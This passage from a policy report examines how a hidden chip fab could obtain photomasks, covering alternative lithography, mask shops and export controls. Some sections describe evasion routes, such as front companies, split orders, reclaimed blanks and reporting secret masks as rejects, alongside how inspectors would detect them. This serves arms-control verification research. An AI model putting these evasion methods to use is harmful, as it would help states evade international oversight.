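Mapper built its demonstrator between 2005 and 2007 and had still not reached its target a decade later. *High throughput Maskless Lithography* (Stegemann, 2018), a company presentation, lists an output of more than 450 wafers a month for a machine with 65,000 beams, compared with fewer than 25 for a single-beam machine. Mapper planned a successor with more than a million beams and an output above 5,000 wafers a month, but went bankrupt on 28 December 2018 (ASML, 2019).

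ASML bought Mapper's patents and offered jobs to most of its staff, but did not continue developing the technology. Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits* reports that the American company KLA dropped a similar project in 2014 because chipmakers would not fund it. TSMC had also invested in direct writing but, like most chipmakers, put its money into EUV. A state without EUV would have more reason to persist and would not need a profit, but it would still have to solve the technical problems that Mapper had not solved after more than ten years.

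That left the American company Multibeam as the only seller of multi-beam machines for writing wafers. LaPedus's *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* reports that the company's new machine has about 18 small columns, each with one beam. Multibeam's *Our Products* gives a typical speed of one to two wafers an hour per writing chamber. It also lists up to 25 an hour, but only for marking chips with identification codes, which cover very little of the wafer.

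The table applies these speeds to the hidden fab in the earlier example, which prints 10,000 wafers a month. It assumes the fab draws only its 12 most critical layers with electron beams, which takes 120,000 exposures a month. Where a source gives an hourly speed, the table assumes the machine runs 80 per cent of the time.

| Machine | Exposures a month | Machines needed |
|---|---|---|
| One beam of 1 microampere | 100 | 1,200 |
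| Mapper, 2018 | 450 | 270 |
| Multibeam, one chamber | 580–1,170 | 100–205 |
| Mapper's planned 10 wafers an hour | 5,840 | 21 |
| Latest immersion scanner, two to four exposures per layer | 180,000 | 2–3 |

Neither company's machine could draw those layers. The finest wires in SMIC's newest chips are about 16 nanometres wide, whereas Multibeam lists a minimum of 50 nanometres for dense patterns, and Mapper showed lines of 40 nanometres in 2017. According to LaPedus, an immersion scanner can print features as small as 38 nanometres without multi-patterning, so the electron-beam machines would need multi-patterning as well. Multibeam also allows an alignment error of up to 30 per cent of the line width, which is 9 nanometres on a 30-nanometre line, while a 7-nanometre-class process can tolerate perhaps 3 nanometres.

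Multibeam does not aim the machine at leading-edge logic or memory chips. Multibeam (2026) announced an order from National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, which will use the machine mainly to develop wiring between chips in a package. The machine could help a state that kept to an old AI chip and packed more copies of it together, since it could draw the silicon base that connects them without new masks. But a hidden fab that ordered 100 writing chambers would be much easier to notice than one that ordered 550 blanks. Multibeam's announcement names only one other customer, the American chipmaker SkyWater.

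### Stamping the pattern

Nanoimprint lithography presses a patterned quartz plate, called a template, into liquid resin on the wafer. A flash of ultraviolet light hardens the resin, and the machine lifts the template away. The process uses no lens or scanner.

The template serves as the mask, and a mask shop has to write it with an electron beam. It is harder to write than an ordinary mask because its pattern is the same size as the one on the chip, while an ordinary mask's pattern is four times larger. The shop can write one master and stamp working copies from it, but each copy needs its own quartz plate.

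Nanoimprint would make the hidden fab more dependent on a supply of plates, because templates touch the wafer and wear out quickly. Patsnap, a patent-search company that summarises Canon's results, gives a target life of 1,000 wafers. Canon reached 81 batches with a test template, or about 2,000 wafers if a batch is the usual 25. The hidden fab prints 120,000 wafers a year. If it stamped its 12 critical layers and each template lasted 1,000 wafers, it would need 1,440 working templates a year, compared with 550 blanks for all its ordinary masks.

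Three of Canon's four-station machines, each printing 90 wafers an hour, would be fast enough for 1.44 million exposures a year. Defects are the main obstacle. Patsnap reports that Canon had cut one type, places where the resin fails to fill the template, to below 1 per square centimetre. At 1 per square centimetre, an AI chip of 665 square millimetres would have almost 7 of these defects in every stamped layer. A chip with spare cores could work despite some defects, but not the dozens that would build up over 12 layers. For half the chips to have none, the density would have to be below 0.009 per square centimetre, about 100 times lower.

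Flash memory tolerates defects better because it has spare cells and error correction, and flash makers have tried nanoimprint first. Canon delivered a machine to the Japanese company Toshiba Memory, now called Kioxia (Canon, 2017), and hoped for mass production by 2019. According to Asia Times' *Canon on cusp of nanoimprint chip-making revolution* (2022), Kioxia was still not using the machine for mass production and reportedly planned to start in 2025. In 2024 Canon shipped a machine to the Texas Institute for Electronics for research and prototypes, which van Gerven (2024), in *Canon finds first customer for nanoimprint tool*, calls its first official sale. No chipmaker appears to have confirmed using nanoimprint in volume production.

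Canon (2024) describes its nanoimprint machine's 14-nanometre lines as equivalent to the 5-nanometre generation, a comparison that covers only line width. LaPedus names alignment between layers as nanoimprint's general drawback and says chipmakers use the method mainly in niches. Canon (2026) has since adapted it to flatten wafers with an unpatterned glass plate.

Japanese companies still expect some demand for nanoimprint. The mask maker Dai Nippon Printing (DNP) has made a template with 10-nanometre lines and plans mass production in 2027. It hopes for 4 billion yen of nanoimprint sales in its 2030 financial year, a tenth of what AGC hoped to earn from EUV blanks by 2025. According to *Japan's DNP targets 2027 mass production of 1.4nm nanoimprint templates* in Tom's Hardware, TSMC and Samsung will probably keep using EUV for most of their patterning.

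The commercial argument for nanoimprint is cost, and Asia Times cites possible savings of 40 per cent in processing. SemiAnalysis' *Nanoimprint Lithography* argues that other penalties outweigh the savings. A state running a hidden fab would care less about cost than about avoiding scanners, so it might use nanoimprint where a commercial chipmaker would not.

### Do X-ray machines need masks?

Substrate, a start-up in the San Francisco Bay Area, says it has built a chip-printing machine that gets its X-rays from a particle accelerator. Bloomberg Government's *Thiel-Backed Chip Startup Is Seeking to Crack ASML Dominance* (2025) rates its chances of success as low.

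It is unclear whether Substrate's lithography machine uses a mask. Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators* notes that the company's official description never mentions one. The article suggests, while calling this speculation, that the machine may write directly on the wafer, which would be orders of magnitude too slow for mass production. According to Heise's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC*, Substrate claims very high acceleration without giving figures. This doesn't settle the question, because the machine would have to move the wafer quickly with or without a mask.

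Earlier X-ray machines used masks. SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* reports that MIT researchers made working devices with X-rays in 1972 and that IBM built chips this way in the 1990s. X-rays are hard to focus, so these machines typically held the mask close to the wafer and printed the pattern at full size. Xpert.Digital, a business blog and a weak source, lists the need for extremely stable masks among the reasons the technology failed. If Substrate's machine needs a mask, an ordinary blank would probably not work, because the glass would absorb most of the X-rays. A hidden fab would then need a different kind of blank that is even rarer.

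### New blanks from old plates

The glass in a mask usually outlasts the pattern on it. A mask shop could strip the film off a rejected or worn-out plate, polish the glass and coat it again. This would avoid China's shortage of pure silica, since the old plates already contain imported glass.

Chromium is the easiest film to remove, because some liquids dissolve it and hardly affect the silica glass beneath. Molybdenum silicide is harder, because the chemicals that attack it tend to attack the glass too. The plasma that first cut the pattern may also have left shallow steps in the glass. A step 4 nanometres high would delay 193-nanometre light by about 4 degrees of phase, so the old pattern could show up faintly in the new one unless the shop polished the step away. Plates that failed before use would be better than worn ones, since long exposure to the laser can change the glass.

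There should be enough discarded plates. Chinese mask shops may throw away about 7,200 a month, according to the earlier estimate. If only 1 per cent of those had glass good enough for 193-nanometre light, the state could collect 864 a year. The hidden fab needs 155 to 310 advanced blanks, so it would have enough even if it ruined more than half of the plates collected.

To recoat a mask, the state would still need a coating machine, a good recipe and a way to inspect the film, and Chinese phase-shifting films reportedly have about ten times as many defects as Japanese ones. For EUV, it would have to strip and rebuild the mirror, which takes the same ion-beam machine as making a new blank. It could try to remove just the absorber, but the ruthenium coat protecting the mirror is only a few nanometres thick.

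### Large fabs and small runs

Of these routes, only reclaimed plates could support a large AI chip fab soon, because the fab would keep using ordinary scanners. Nanoimprint is fast enough, but would need far fewer defects and better alignment. X-ray printing is too uncertain to plan around.

Direct writing suits small runs. Even if a machine like Mapper's could draw fine enough patterns, at 450 exposures a month it would finish only 450 wafers a year, because each wafer has 12 critical layers. At 60 dies a wafer and a 30 per cent yield, that is 8,100 working dies a year, or 0.4 per cent of the hidden fab's output.

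Electron-beam writing could be more useful while the state was still developing its process, when a fab uses the most blanks. A test needs only a few dies per wafer, so a fine, slow beam is enough. At 10 nanoamperes, a hundredth of the current in the first example, one fully exposed 665-square-millimetre die takes about 5.5 hours. Xizhi's reported line width of 8 nanometres would be fine enough for these tests. Engineers could test transistors and wiring before ordering a full mask set. They would still need masks to learn how their scanner distorts each pattern, because an electron beam does not reproduce those distortions.

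## Does it matter whether a fab makes its own masks?

A hidden fab that prints with ordinary scanners needs masks, which it could get from an independent merchant shop or from a captive shop, which belongs to the chipmaker it serves. To order from a merchant, the fab has to send the chip's layout and a delivery address, which leaves records that inspectors can look for. With a captive shop, a blank can be made into a mask and used to print wafers without the mask leaving the company.

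### Who makes the advanced masks

TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC have their own mask shops. The main companies that make masks for others are Tekscend Photomask and DNP, both Japanese, and the American company Photronics. Chipmakers' own shops had 64 per cent of a $4.0 billion market in 2018, according to SEMI's *Renaissance in the photomask market* (2019). SEMI sells newer figures for both groups in its *Photomask Market Characterization Report* (2026).

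Mask making has shifted back and forth between chipmakers' own (captive) shops and merchants, which make masks for other companies. Photronics' *Form 10-K*, its annual report for the year to October 2025, describes a period when chipmakers sold or closed their shops because they made too few masks to keep the expensive machines busy. Some captive shops then invested faster than the merchants, to be ready for new processes, and won back most of the market. More recently, work has been moving towards the merchants again.

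Tekscend Photomask had 37.8 per cent of merchant mask sales in 2024, according to SEMI figures cited in its June 2026 annual report. If it kept that share, its revenue of 129.6 billion yen (about $864 million) in the year to March 2026 implies a merchant market of about $2.3 billion. Photronics' *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports quarterly chip mask sales of $155 million, or $620 million a year at that rate, which would be about 27 per cent of that market. DNP, Hoya and several smaller companies share the remaining third.

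There is no public figure for merchant and captive shops' shares of advanced masks, but they can be roughly estimated. Photronics earned 44 per cent of its chip-mask revenue from masks for 28-nanometre and finer chips. If the same is true of all merchants, they sell about $1 billion of these masks a year. If captive shops now have 60 per cent of the whole market, their masks are worth about $3.4 billion, and perhaps four-fifths of that is for 28 nanometres and below. Merchants would then have about a quarter of the advanced market.

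Their share is probably much smaller at 7 nanometres and below. Photronics is still preparing a factory in South Korea to make 8-nanometre masks and does not have a complete line for EUV masks. It supplies EUV masks for research through partners and is waiting for more demand before buying the rest of the equipment. Tekscend is further ahead and makes EUV masks in Japan and at a joint venture in Dresden.

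### Why chipmakers keep their own shops

One advantage of making masks in-house is close contact between the fab's engineers and the mask shop's. The software that corrects a mask's pattern has to allow for how the mask shop will write and etch it, so each side learns from the other's mistakes. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations*, a panellist named Jeon says this gives chipmakers with captive shops an advantage in using curved mask patterns. Captive shops already use them on difficult parts of a chip, and the technique seems to be spreading to merchant mask shops.

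A large chipmaker also has enough work to keep a mask shop busy. Memory makers produce more of their own masks than logic makers do, which Tekscend attributes to their need for economies of scale. They still send out work when their own shops are full, and Photronics expects captive shops to outsource more.

Chipmakers can also share a mask shop or sell one. The American chipmaker GlobalFoundries owns half of the Dresden joint venture. In 2019 GlobalFoundries sold the equipment from its own mask line to Tekscend's predecessor, which moved it to a new site in Texas. Tekscend now supplies GlobalFoundries' American fabs.

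Foreign governments can restrict what merchant mask makers sell to SMIC, which gives it a further reason to make its own masks. A state planning a hidden fab would have the same reason, and would also want to keep the chip design from outsiders.

### China's mask shops

Before 2020, China's independent mask shops mostly made masks for chips with features of 250 to 500 nanometres, according to HK01. SMIC's own shop was the only Chinese one that could make masks for 28 nanometres and below. Toppan, a Japanese company whose mask business is now Tekscend, and Photronics' joint venture with DNP supplied almost all the rest.

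Most of the country's fifteen or more independent shops have opened since then. Guanshi Technology is spending about 2 billion yuan ($280 million) on its factory in Ningbo, and Xinrui committed 3.1 billion yuan to a project in Guangzhou. Some chipmakers have also built their own shops. DIGITIMES reported in 2024 that the contract chipmaker Nexchip was starting to make masks, as TSMC and SMIC do.

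China Resources Microelectronics, a chip company, took 20 months to build a mask factory in Wuxi and open its production line. It broke ground in November 2022, at a cost of about 1.3 billion yuan, or $180 million (China Daily's *CR Mirco launches photomask production project* (2022)), and the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2024) reported the line's opening in July 2024. HK01 says that the line began volume production of 90-nanometre masks in the second half of that year.

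HK01 also says that China's mask makers advanced from 130 to 14 nanometres in five years. That probably describes captive shops, because the independent ones it names are well behind. One of them, Longtu, makes 90-nanometre masks and has sent customers 65-nanometre samples. HK01 says about 10 per cent of the masks used in China are made domestically, and under 3 per cent of those for 28 nanometres and below. These figures almost certainly exclude the masks SMIC makes for itself.

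According to HK01, SMIC is spending another 5.8 billion yuan (about $820 million) on a new mask line in Shanghai. SMIC does not appear to have confirmed this, so the amount is uncertain. If capacity cost the same per mask as at Guanshi's factory, 5.8 billion yuan would pay for about 36,000 masks a year. SMIC's line would probably make far fewer, since finer masks need more expensive machines. The hidden fab in the base case needs about 383 good masks a year (3 designs × 85 masks × 1.5 copies). That would be about 1 per cent of 36,000, or about 3 per cent if SMIC's line made only 12,000.

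Foreign-owned mask makers in China are under pressure. Tekscend has owned all of its Shanghai mask company since 2014, when it bought out a Chinese state research institute. Silicon Semiconductor's *Toppan Photomasks Approves New Advanced Production Capacity in China* reported an $80 million expansion there, on top of an earlier $20 million. The Shanghai company had sales of 19.7 billion yen (about $130 million) in the year to March 2026, but its operating margin was 9 per cent, compared with 38 per cent at Tekscend's Taiwanese subsidiary. Tekscend blames local competition and the Chinese government's push for domestic supplies, and plans to invest selectively in China. Photronics has two factories in China, which now focus on masks for 28- and 22-nanometre chips.

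These companies would be the most useful sources for an inspector, because they are based in Japan and the United States. But they probably don't make the critical masks for China's most advanced chips, and they may lose more of their other business to Chinese shops, whose records Beijing could control.

### What each kind of shop would reveal

A merchant mask shop necessarily learns a good deal about its customers. Chipmakers normally order a whole set from one shop, because its masks tend to have matching errors and so line up better. The shop can therefore get a fair idea of the process from the number of masks, and it can tell what kind of chip it is from the layout. An AI chip is easy to recognise because it is very large and repeats the same core many times. From later orders for the same masks, the shop could estimate how fast they wear out, and so roughly how many wafers the fab prints.

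| What inspectors want to know | Merchant shop | Captive shop |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks received | Blank makers' sales records | Blank makers' sales records |
| Machines and their use | Orders and service visits | Orders and service visits |
| Number of designs and layers | Customers' orders | Internal files |
| Type of chip | Customers' layout data | Internal files |
| Where the masks go | Delivery addresses | Internal transfers |
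| How long production continues | Repeat orders | Internal files |

Service visits may reveal less about older machines. Tekscend maintains some that their makers no longer support and develops replacement parts for them, sometimes with other suppliers. A captive shop could do the same, although it would be harder with an advanced writer.

### Ordering through a front company

If a state set up a front company that claimed to design chips, and used it to buy masks for a hidden fab from a foreign merchant, the company would have trouble before it placed its first order. Photronics qualifies each new customer by checking that its own masks and measurements agree with the customer's. According to Tekscend, customers also usually approve the individual writers and inspection machines, because two machines of the same model can behave differently. A designer without a factory can't do these tests,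 so the merchant would expect to deal with the fab that will print the chips. If the front company named a declared fab, an inspector could ask that fab whether it knew the company.

The order would also be large. HK01 puts the price of a 7-nanometre mask set at about $15 million, which is 22 per cent of the roughly $68 million that Photronics earned from advanced chip masks in one quarter. Few merchants can make such a set, and they would remember a new customer who asked for one.

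Inspectors would have few orders to check. George Macricostas, Photronics' chief executive, told analysts that a single advanced mask set can change a quarter's revenue by "a couple of million plus dollars". At $2 million each, $68 million a quarter would pay for only 34 sets. Inspectors could trace each advanced set to the fab that received it and ignore most of Photronics' customers, who number about 636.

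Fast delivery might help the front company. Merchant mask shops deliver advanced masks in about two weeks and simpler ones in two or three days, so the hidden fab could have its masks before anyone reviewed the order. The fab could keep printing with them after a review, but the order records would remain, and a delivery address would give investigators a strong lead.

The state could split the mask set among suppliers so that each order looks ordinary. Photronics says most customers use more than one mask supplier, though they usually order complete sets. Chinese merchant mask shops could make many of the 37 to 61 coarse masks in the hidden fab's set, and an order for 40 coarse masks would look like an order for an older chip. The critical masks would still have to come from a shop with advanced machines.

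A declared chipmaker would be a much better front than a new company. Merchant mask shops already take overflow work from chipmakers' in-house shops, so a chipmaker could order a mask set in its own name, receive it at its usual address and pass it on to a clandestine fab without the merchant seeing anything unusual. To detect this, inspectors would have to follow the masks to the declared fab and check that it was using them.

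### Supply from a declared fab's own shop

A chipmaker with its own mask shop would not need a merchant mask maker. The shop would handle the hidden fab's design as another internal job, and nobody outside the company would see an order or a layout. The glass in a set of 85 masks weighs about 27 kilograms, so a van could deliver the set in one trip.

Deliveries to another fab might not look suspicious either. Photronics says captive shops sell to other chipmakers on rare occasions. If SMIC's shop made Hua Hong's masks as part of their licensing deal, it would regularly send advanced masks to another company.

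Supplying a hidden fab from a chipmaker's existing mask shop would be easier for the state than building a secret mask shop. Photronics says that mask-writing and inspection machines usually take a year or more to arrive. The existing shop already has the machines and a reason to buy advanced blanks. It could also test Chinese blanks for the hidden fab, since HK01 reports that some chipmakers with their own mask shops can develop materials jointly with suppliers.

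### Counting the plates

Inspectors at a declared shop could check whether every blank was accounted for. The blanks the shop used in a year should equal its opening stock plus the blanks it received, minus its closing stock. Each used blank should be a good mask, a reject or a plate still in production.

Suppose a captive shop uses 10,000 blanks a year, has a 94 per cent yield and secretly makes the hidden fab's 383 masks. It could report those masks as rejects, as in the earlier EUV example.

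| | Actual | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks used | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Good masks for the declared fab | 9,017 | 9,017 |
| Good masks for the hidden fab | 383 | 0 |
| Rejects | 600 | 983 |
| Yield | 94% | 90.2% |

The rejected plates would be better evidence than the lower yield, which would not prove anything because yields fall when a shop starts a new process. The shop would have to show inspectors 983 rejects but would have only 600, so it would need 383 dummy plates. If it got them, 39 per cent of the pile would be dummies, and a random sample of ten plates would have a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.61¹⁰) of including at least one.

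Inspectors would also need a way to recognise a dummy. Blank makers could engrave a number on the edge of each plate and give inspectors a list of the numbers they had shipped. A shop that substituted cheap or old plates would then have to forge the numbers. Breaking the rejects after the count would stop the shop from stripping and recoating them to make blanks that no supplier had recorded.

Counting masks at the mask shop would not be enough. The shop could honestly report all 9,400 good masks and send them to the declared fab, which could pass 383 of them to the hidden fab and claim they had worn out. Inspectors would also have to count the masks in the declared fab's store and see the worn ones before the fab destroyed them. Otherwise, a hidden fab that printed the same chip as the declared one could get all its masks this way.

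Production records would help check the numbers. Tekscend uses past data from each machine to predict when an order will be ready, and a large captive shop probably keeps similar records. A rejected plate with no record of writing or inspection would be suspicious. The shop could falsify its records, but the false records would have to match the blank deliveries, the plates on the shelves and the hours on each mask writer.

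A hidden fab that kept one chip design would be much harder to find this way. It needs about 170 masks over five years, or 34 a year, which is 0.34 per cent of the shop's 10,000 plates. The shop could claim that it had broken that many and thrown away the pieces. If inspectors insisted on seeing every reject, the shop would need 34 dummies. These would make up about 5 per cent of the rejects, and inspectors who sampled 60 plates would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. But counting plates would not reveal masks made before inspections began.

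### Trade secrets

Inspectors can do most of this checking without looking at chip designs, by counting plates and reading the numbers on their edges. That would avoid one of the strongest objections, since the layouts often belong to the chipmaker's customers. To confirm that a declared mask carries the declared design, however, inspectors would have to compare the two.

The count would reveal the shop's yield, because inspectors would know how many blanks it used and how many good masks it made. Competitors would like to know the yield, and customers could use it to negotiate lower prices. The number of masks per design would also reveal part of the chipmaker's process, such as how many layers need multi-patterning.

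Mask shops would also worry about inspectors learning their methods. Photronics says its success depends more on know-how than on patents, and that much of its manufacturing technology is unpatented. A patent would still protect an invention after an inspector saw it, but an unpatented etching recipe loses its value once a rival knows it.

One answer is to let a neutral party handle the data. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent verification bodies and ways of sharing data that protect companies' secrets. The paper is about detecting tampering with chips, but the idea would suit a mask shop. An auditor could see the full figures and tell the other governments only whether the count balanced to within, for example, 20 plates. That limit would catch the 383 missing masks, and even 34, but a looser limit of 1 per cent would allow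 100 masks a year to disappear. The governments would also have to agree on an auditor whom both the chipmaker and its foreign rivals trusted.

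## What do export controls cover, and what do they leave free?

No inspectors count plates in mask shops today, and governments learn about trade in mask supplies mainly through export licences, which sellers must obtain before shipping certain goods abroad. Each government publishes a list of these goods with technical thresholds. Officials can grant a licence, refuse it or attach conditions, so a listed item is not necessarily banned. An unlisted item can usually leave the country without any official asking who will use it.

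### One shared list and several national ones

Most export control lists start from the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states agree on controls for weapons and for civilian goods with military uses. Its members include Austria, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia, South Korea and the United States, but not China or Taiwan. Each member writes the agreed entries into its own law and decides which exports to license. Category 3.B.1 covers chipmaking equipment, and national lists keep the numbering, so an EUV blank is item 3B001.j in both European and American law.

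New entries on the Wassenaar list need the consent of every member, including Russia, so governments have recently acted in smaller groups instead. The current EU list, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), has applied since November 2025 and binds both Austria and the Netherlands. Its shared entries follow the Wassenaar list of December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The regulation also adds controls that all EU states accepted in May 2025, apparently the entries numbered in the 500s. ChemRadar, a regulatory news service, lists EUV pellicles, masks and reticles among the additions.

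Japan had already added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its export controls in July 2023. They include EUV pellicles, the machines that make them, and the machines that coat and inspect EUV masks, according to Hamamoto (2026), *Japan's Semiconductor Export Controls Explained*. Hamamoto's company sells export-control software, but the broad outline matches other accounts. Japan also controlled the software for using the new items, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023). The rules apply to all destinations, according to CSIS's *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*. However, exporters can use simplified bulk licences for 42 destinations and need individual ones for about 160 others, including China.

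Hamamoto says that Japan added mask-writing and nanoimprint machines to its export controls in May 2025. The Wassenaar list already covered the better mask writers, so this change presumably extended controls to machines that the older wording missed.

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export licensing, widened the American controls on chipmaking equipment in October 2023 and gathered them under entries 3B001 and 3B002 (*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). These entries now include EUV pellicles, the machines that make them, and the machines that coat and inspect EUV blanks. A further rule added EUV masks in September 2024, after extensive discussions with international partners, according to Federal Register (2024). The trade group SIA (2024) welcomed the rule's exception, which spares exporters a licence when they ship to countries that have adopted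 the same controls.

The Netherlands announced its own rules in June 2023, covering EUV pellicles, the machines that make them and some of ASML's immersion scanners. The EU list now covers such scanners too, under a newer entry. The older entry applies to scanners that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, with the feature size calculated as 0.35 × λ / NA. For an immersion scanner that is 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or 50 nanometres, so the older entry covers no immersion scanners. The newer entry changes the constant to 0.25, which gives 36 nanometres, and covers immersion scanners that align one layer with another to within 1.5 nanometres.

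### Which mask supplies need a licence

The table shows when an exporter needs a licence to sell to a destination such as China. It assumes that Japan uses the international wording for entries shared through Wassenaar. A reprint of the American list by the distributor Westcon-Comstor shows that the United States used that wording for masks and EUV blanks.

| Item | European Union | Japan | United States |
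|---|---|---|---|
| EUV blanks | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Machines that coat or inspect EUV blanks | Not listed | Licence since 2023 | Licence since 2023 |
| Finished EUV masks | Licence since 2025 | Licence | Licence since 2024 |
| Finished phase-shift masks for 193 nm light | Licence, except for most memory chips | Same | Same |
| Other DUV masks for ordinary chips | Free | Free | Free, with exceptions for some buyers |
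| EUV pellicles | Licence since 2025, Dutch rule since 2023 | Licence since 2023 | Licence since 2023 |
| Machines that make EUV pellicles | Dutch rule only | Licence since 2023 | Licence since 2023 |
| Mask writers | Licence if the beam spot is under 65 nm and the placement error under 17 nm, or if the error between two layers on the mask is under 23 nm | Same, widened in 2025 | Same |
| DUV blanks | Free | Free, unless the ministry objects | Free, with exceptions for some buyers |
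| DUV pellicles | Free | Free, unless the ministry objects | Free, with exceptions for some buyers |

Japan's entry for finished EUV masks is the least certain. The 2023 draft covered masks and reticles as well as EUV pellicles, according to Global Compliance News, but the final wording may be narrower.

The EU entry for EUV blanks covers a plate with a molybdenum–silicon mirror that is specially designed for EUV and complies with SEMI's P37 standard. It does not cover a bare plate of low-expansion glass, which has no mirror. Read literally, it also excludes coated plates too flawed to comply. A hidden fab could use some of these flawed plates by placing the pattern to cover the defects, but the seller would have to show that they failed the standard.

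An EU company would need a licence to export a fast AI chip, but entry 3B001.g, which controls finished masks, does not cover the masks that print it. That entry covers masks for the chips in entry 3A001, which are specialised types such as chips hardened against radiation. The EU put fast AI chips in a newer entry, 3A501, which starts at a "total processing performance" of 6,000. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length of the numbers in bits. Huawei's 910C reaches about 800 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so it scores about 12,800.

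Other entries close part of the gap. One covers EUV masks for chips of every kind. Another covers phase-shift masks for scanners with a wavelength below 245 nanometres, which includes 193-nanometre masks but not 248-nanometre ones. If a European merchant shop made all 85 masks for a hidden fab's DUV chip, it would need a licence only for the phase-shift masks among the 24 to 48 critical layers. Critical masks made from opaque molybdenum silicide, which blocks light without shifting its phase, would not need one.

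Export controls cover any electron-beam mask writer that a hidden fab would want for its critical layers. Two masks with placement errors of 17 nanometres, the control threshold, would print patterns about 6 nanometres out of line on the wafer (17 ÷ 4 × √2), twice what a 7-nanometre-class process can tolerate. NuFlare's MBM-2000PLUS is far more accurate than the threshold. Laser writers are more likely to fall outside the controls. A 248-nanometre laser cannot focus to a spot much smaller than half its wavelength, which is too wide to meet the spot-size criterion, so the machine needs a licence only if it can align a second layer on the mask to within 23 nanometres.

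The EU list applies to used goods as well as new ones. A European mask shop selling an old writer to China would need the same licence as the manufacturer, but a Chinese shop selling its old writer to another Chinese buyer would not need one.

The EU list does not include DUV blanks, even the best phase-shifting grades. A blank that arrives coated with electron-beam resist could fall under a separate entry for resists, but that entry covers only resists that need a dose of 0.01 microcoulombs per square millimetre (1 microcoulomb per square centimetre) or less. Advanced masks typically use resists that need 50 to 150 microcoulombs per square centimetre, so neither the resist nor the coated blank is controlled. Controls on know-how apply only to the technology for making listed goods, so the international list does not restrict the recipe for a DUV blank, such as the one Fusion acquired with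 SK Enpulse's business. South Korea could restrict it under its own law.

Japan can stop a shipment of unlisted goods through its "catch-all" rule. An exporter needs a licence for any goods if it knows that they may be used for weapons, or if the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry sends it a notice. In October 2025 Japan made end-user checks routine for six categories of unlisted goods. Hamamoto's list of these categories includes integrated circuits and inspection equipment, but not blanks or pellicles. The ministry also publishes a list of 835 organisations that exporters should treat with caution. HK01 reported that one Japanese supplier has started asking its Chinese customers more questions about 193-nanometre blanks, and these rules may be the reason.

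### How American law reaches Japan and Austria

The United States restricts some buyers as well as some goods. Sellers need a licence to send almost anything under American jurisdiction to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List, or to a fab in China that makes advanced chips. Sellers outside the United States may need one too, because American jurisdiction extends to many goods made abroad.

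The main tool for this is the foreign direct product rule, which Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) describes as extending American controls to certain foreign-made goods that incorporate American technology. Some versions cover goods that contain nothing American if the manufacturer used American software or know-how, or if an essential machine in its factory was a product of them. Each version applies only to particular goods or buyers.

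The version of America's foreign direct product rule written for Huawei in 2020 could apply even to a DUV blank. Suppose a Japanese blank maker inspects its blanks with a machine from the American company KLA, and a Chinese mask shop turns one of them into a mask for a Huawei processor. On a plain reading, the blank needs an American licence, even though Japan does not restrict its export. But the rule applies only if the blank maker knows Huawei is involved. A mask shop has little reason to tell its supplier which chip a blank is for, so the rule would be hard to enforce against a blank maker that honestly did not know.

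A December 2024 version of the rule covers foreign chipmaking equipment going to China, but exempts Japan, the Netherlands and most other EU countries because they have similar rules of their own. NuFlare, JEOL and IMS are therefore subject mainly to their own governments' export controls. Intel's majority stake in IMS doesn't by itself change that, because the rule depends on how a machine is made, not on who owns the manufacturer. Since October 2022, Americans anywhere in the world have needed permission to support advanced chip production in China, but a year later the United States exempted those who work for companies headquartered in close partner countries, including Austria, so the requirement doesn't cover IMS's American staff.

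### Servicing and the MATCH Act

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes servicing as a major gap in the controls. The American toolmakers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials cannot service machines in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. In a mask shop attached to such a fab, KLA would likewise be unable to service its inspection machines, while Japanese engineers could still service the mask writers.

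European law treats repair know-how and spare parts differently. The European Commission exempts the minimum know-how needed to install, run, check or repair a machine whose export it has authorised, but the control-list entry for chipmaking equipment also covers specially designed components. If IMS sold a writer to China with a licence, its engineer could advise on a fault without a new licence, but a replacement for the chip that switches the beams would probably need one. Spare parts matter because advanced writers run only for a limited time without them.

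The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would narrow the gap between American and allied rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban sales of DUV immersion scanners anywhere in China. It also names SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, and would presume denial of licences for equipment, servicing, spare parts and technical support at any of their sites. A proposed ban on cryogenic etching machines was dropped in committee.

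The bill would also give American agencies 60 days to identify the equipment and sites covered, and the Commerce Department 150 days to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to adopt equivalent controls. If that failed, the United States would apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies' machines. According to ChinaTalk, the bill would also write existing equipment controls into law, so that no president could drop them without Congress.

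The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that the last of the congressional leaders whose consent was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The negotiators had softened the rule on servicing, so companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines but would not be banned outright. If the president signed the bill on 31 December, the 150 days would end on 30 May 2027, or in late July if they began only after the 60-day survey.

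For mask making, the list of named companies would matter more than the scanner ban. SMIC's own mask shop would count as an SMIC site, so NuFlare and JEOL could need American permission to repair the mask writers there. China's independent mask shops, which have perhaps 40 electron-beam writers between them, are not among the five named companies. The mechanisms that Tom's Hardware describes cover machines and support but not consumables, so they would leave the supply of DUV blanks and pellicles largely unchanged.

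### Buying under another name

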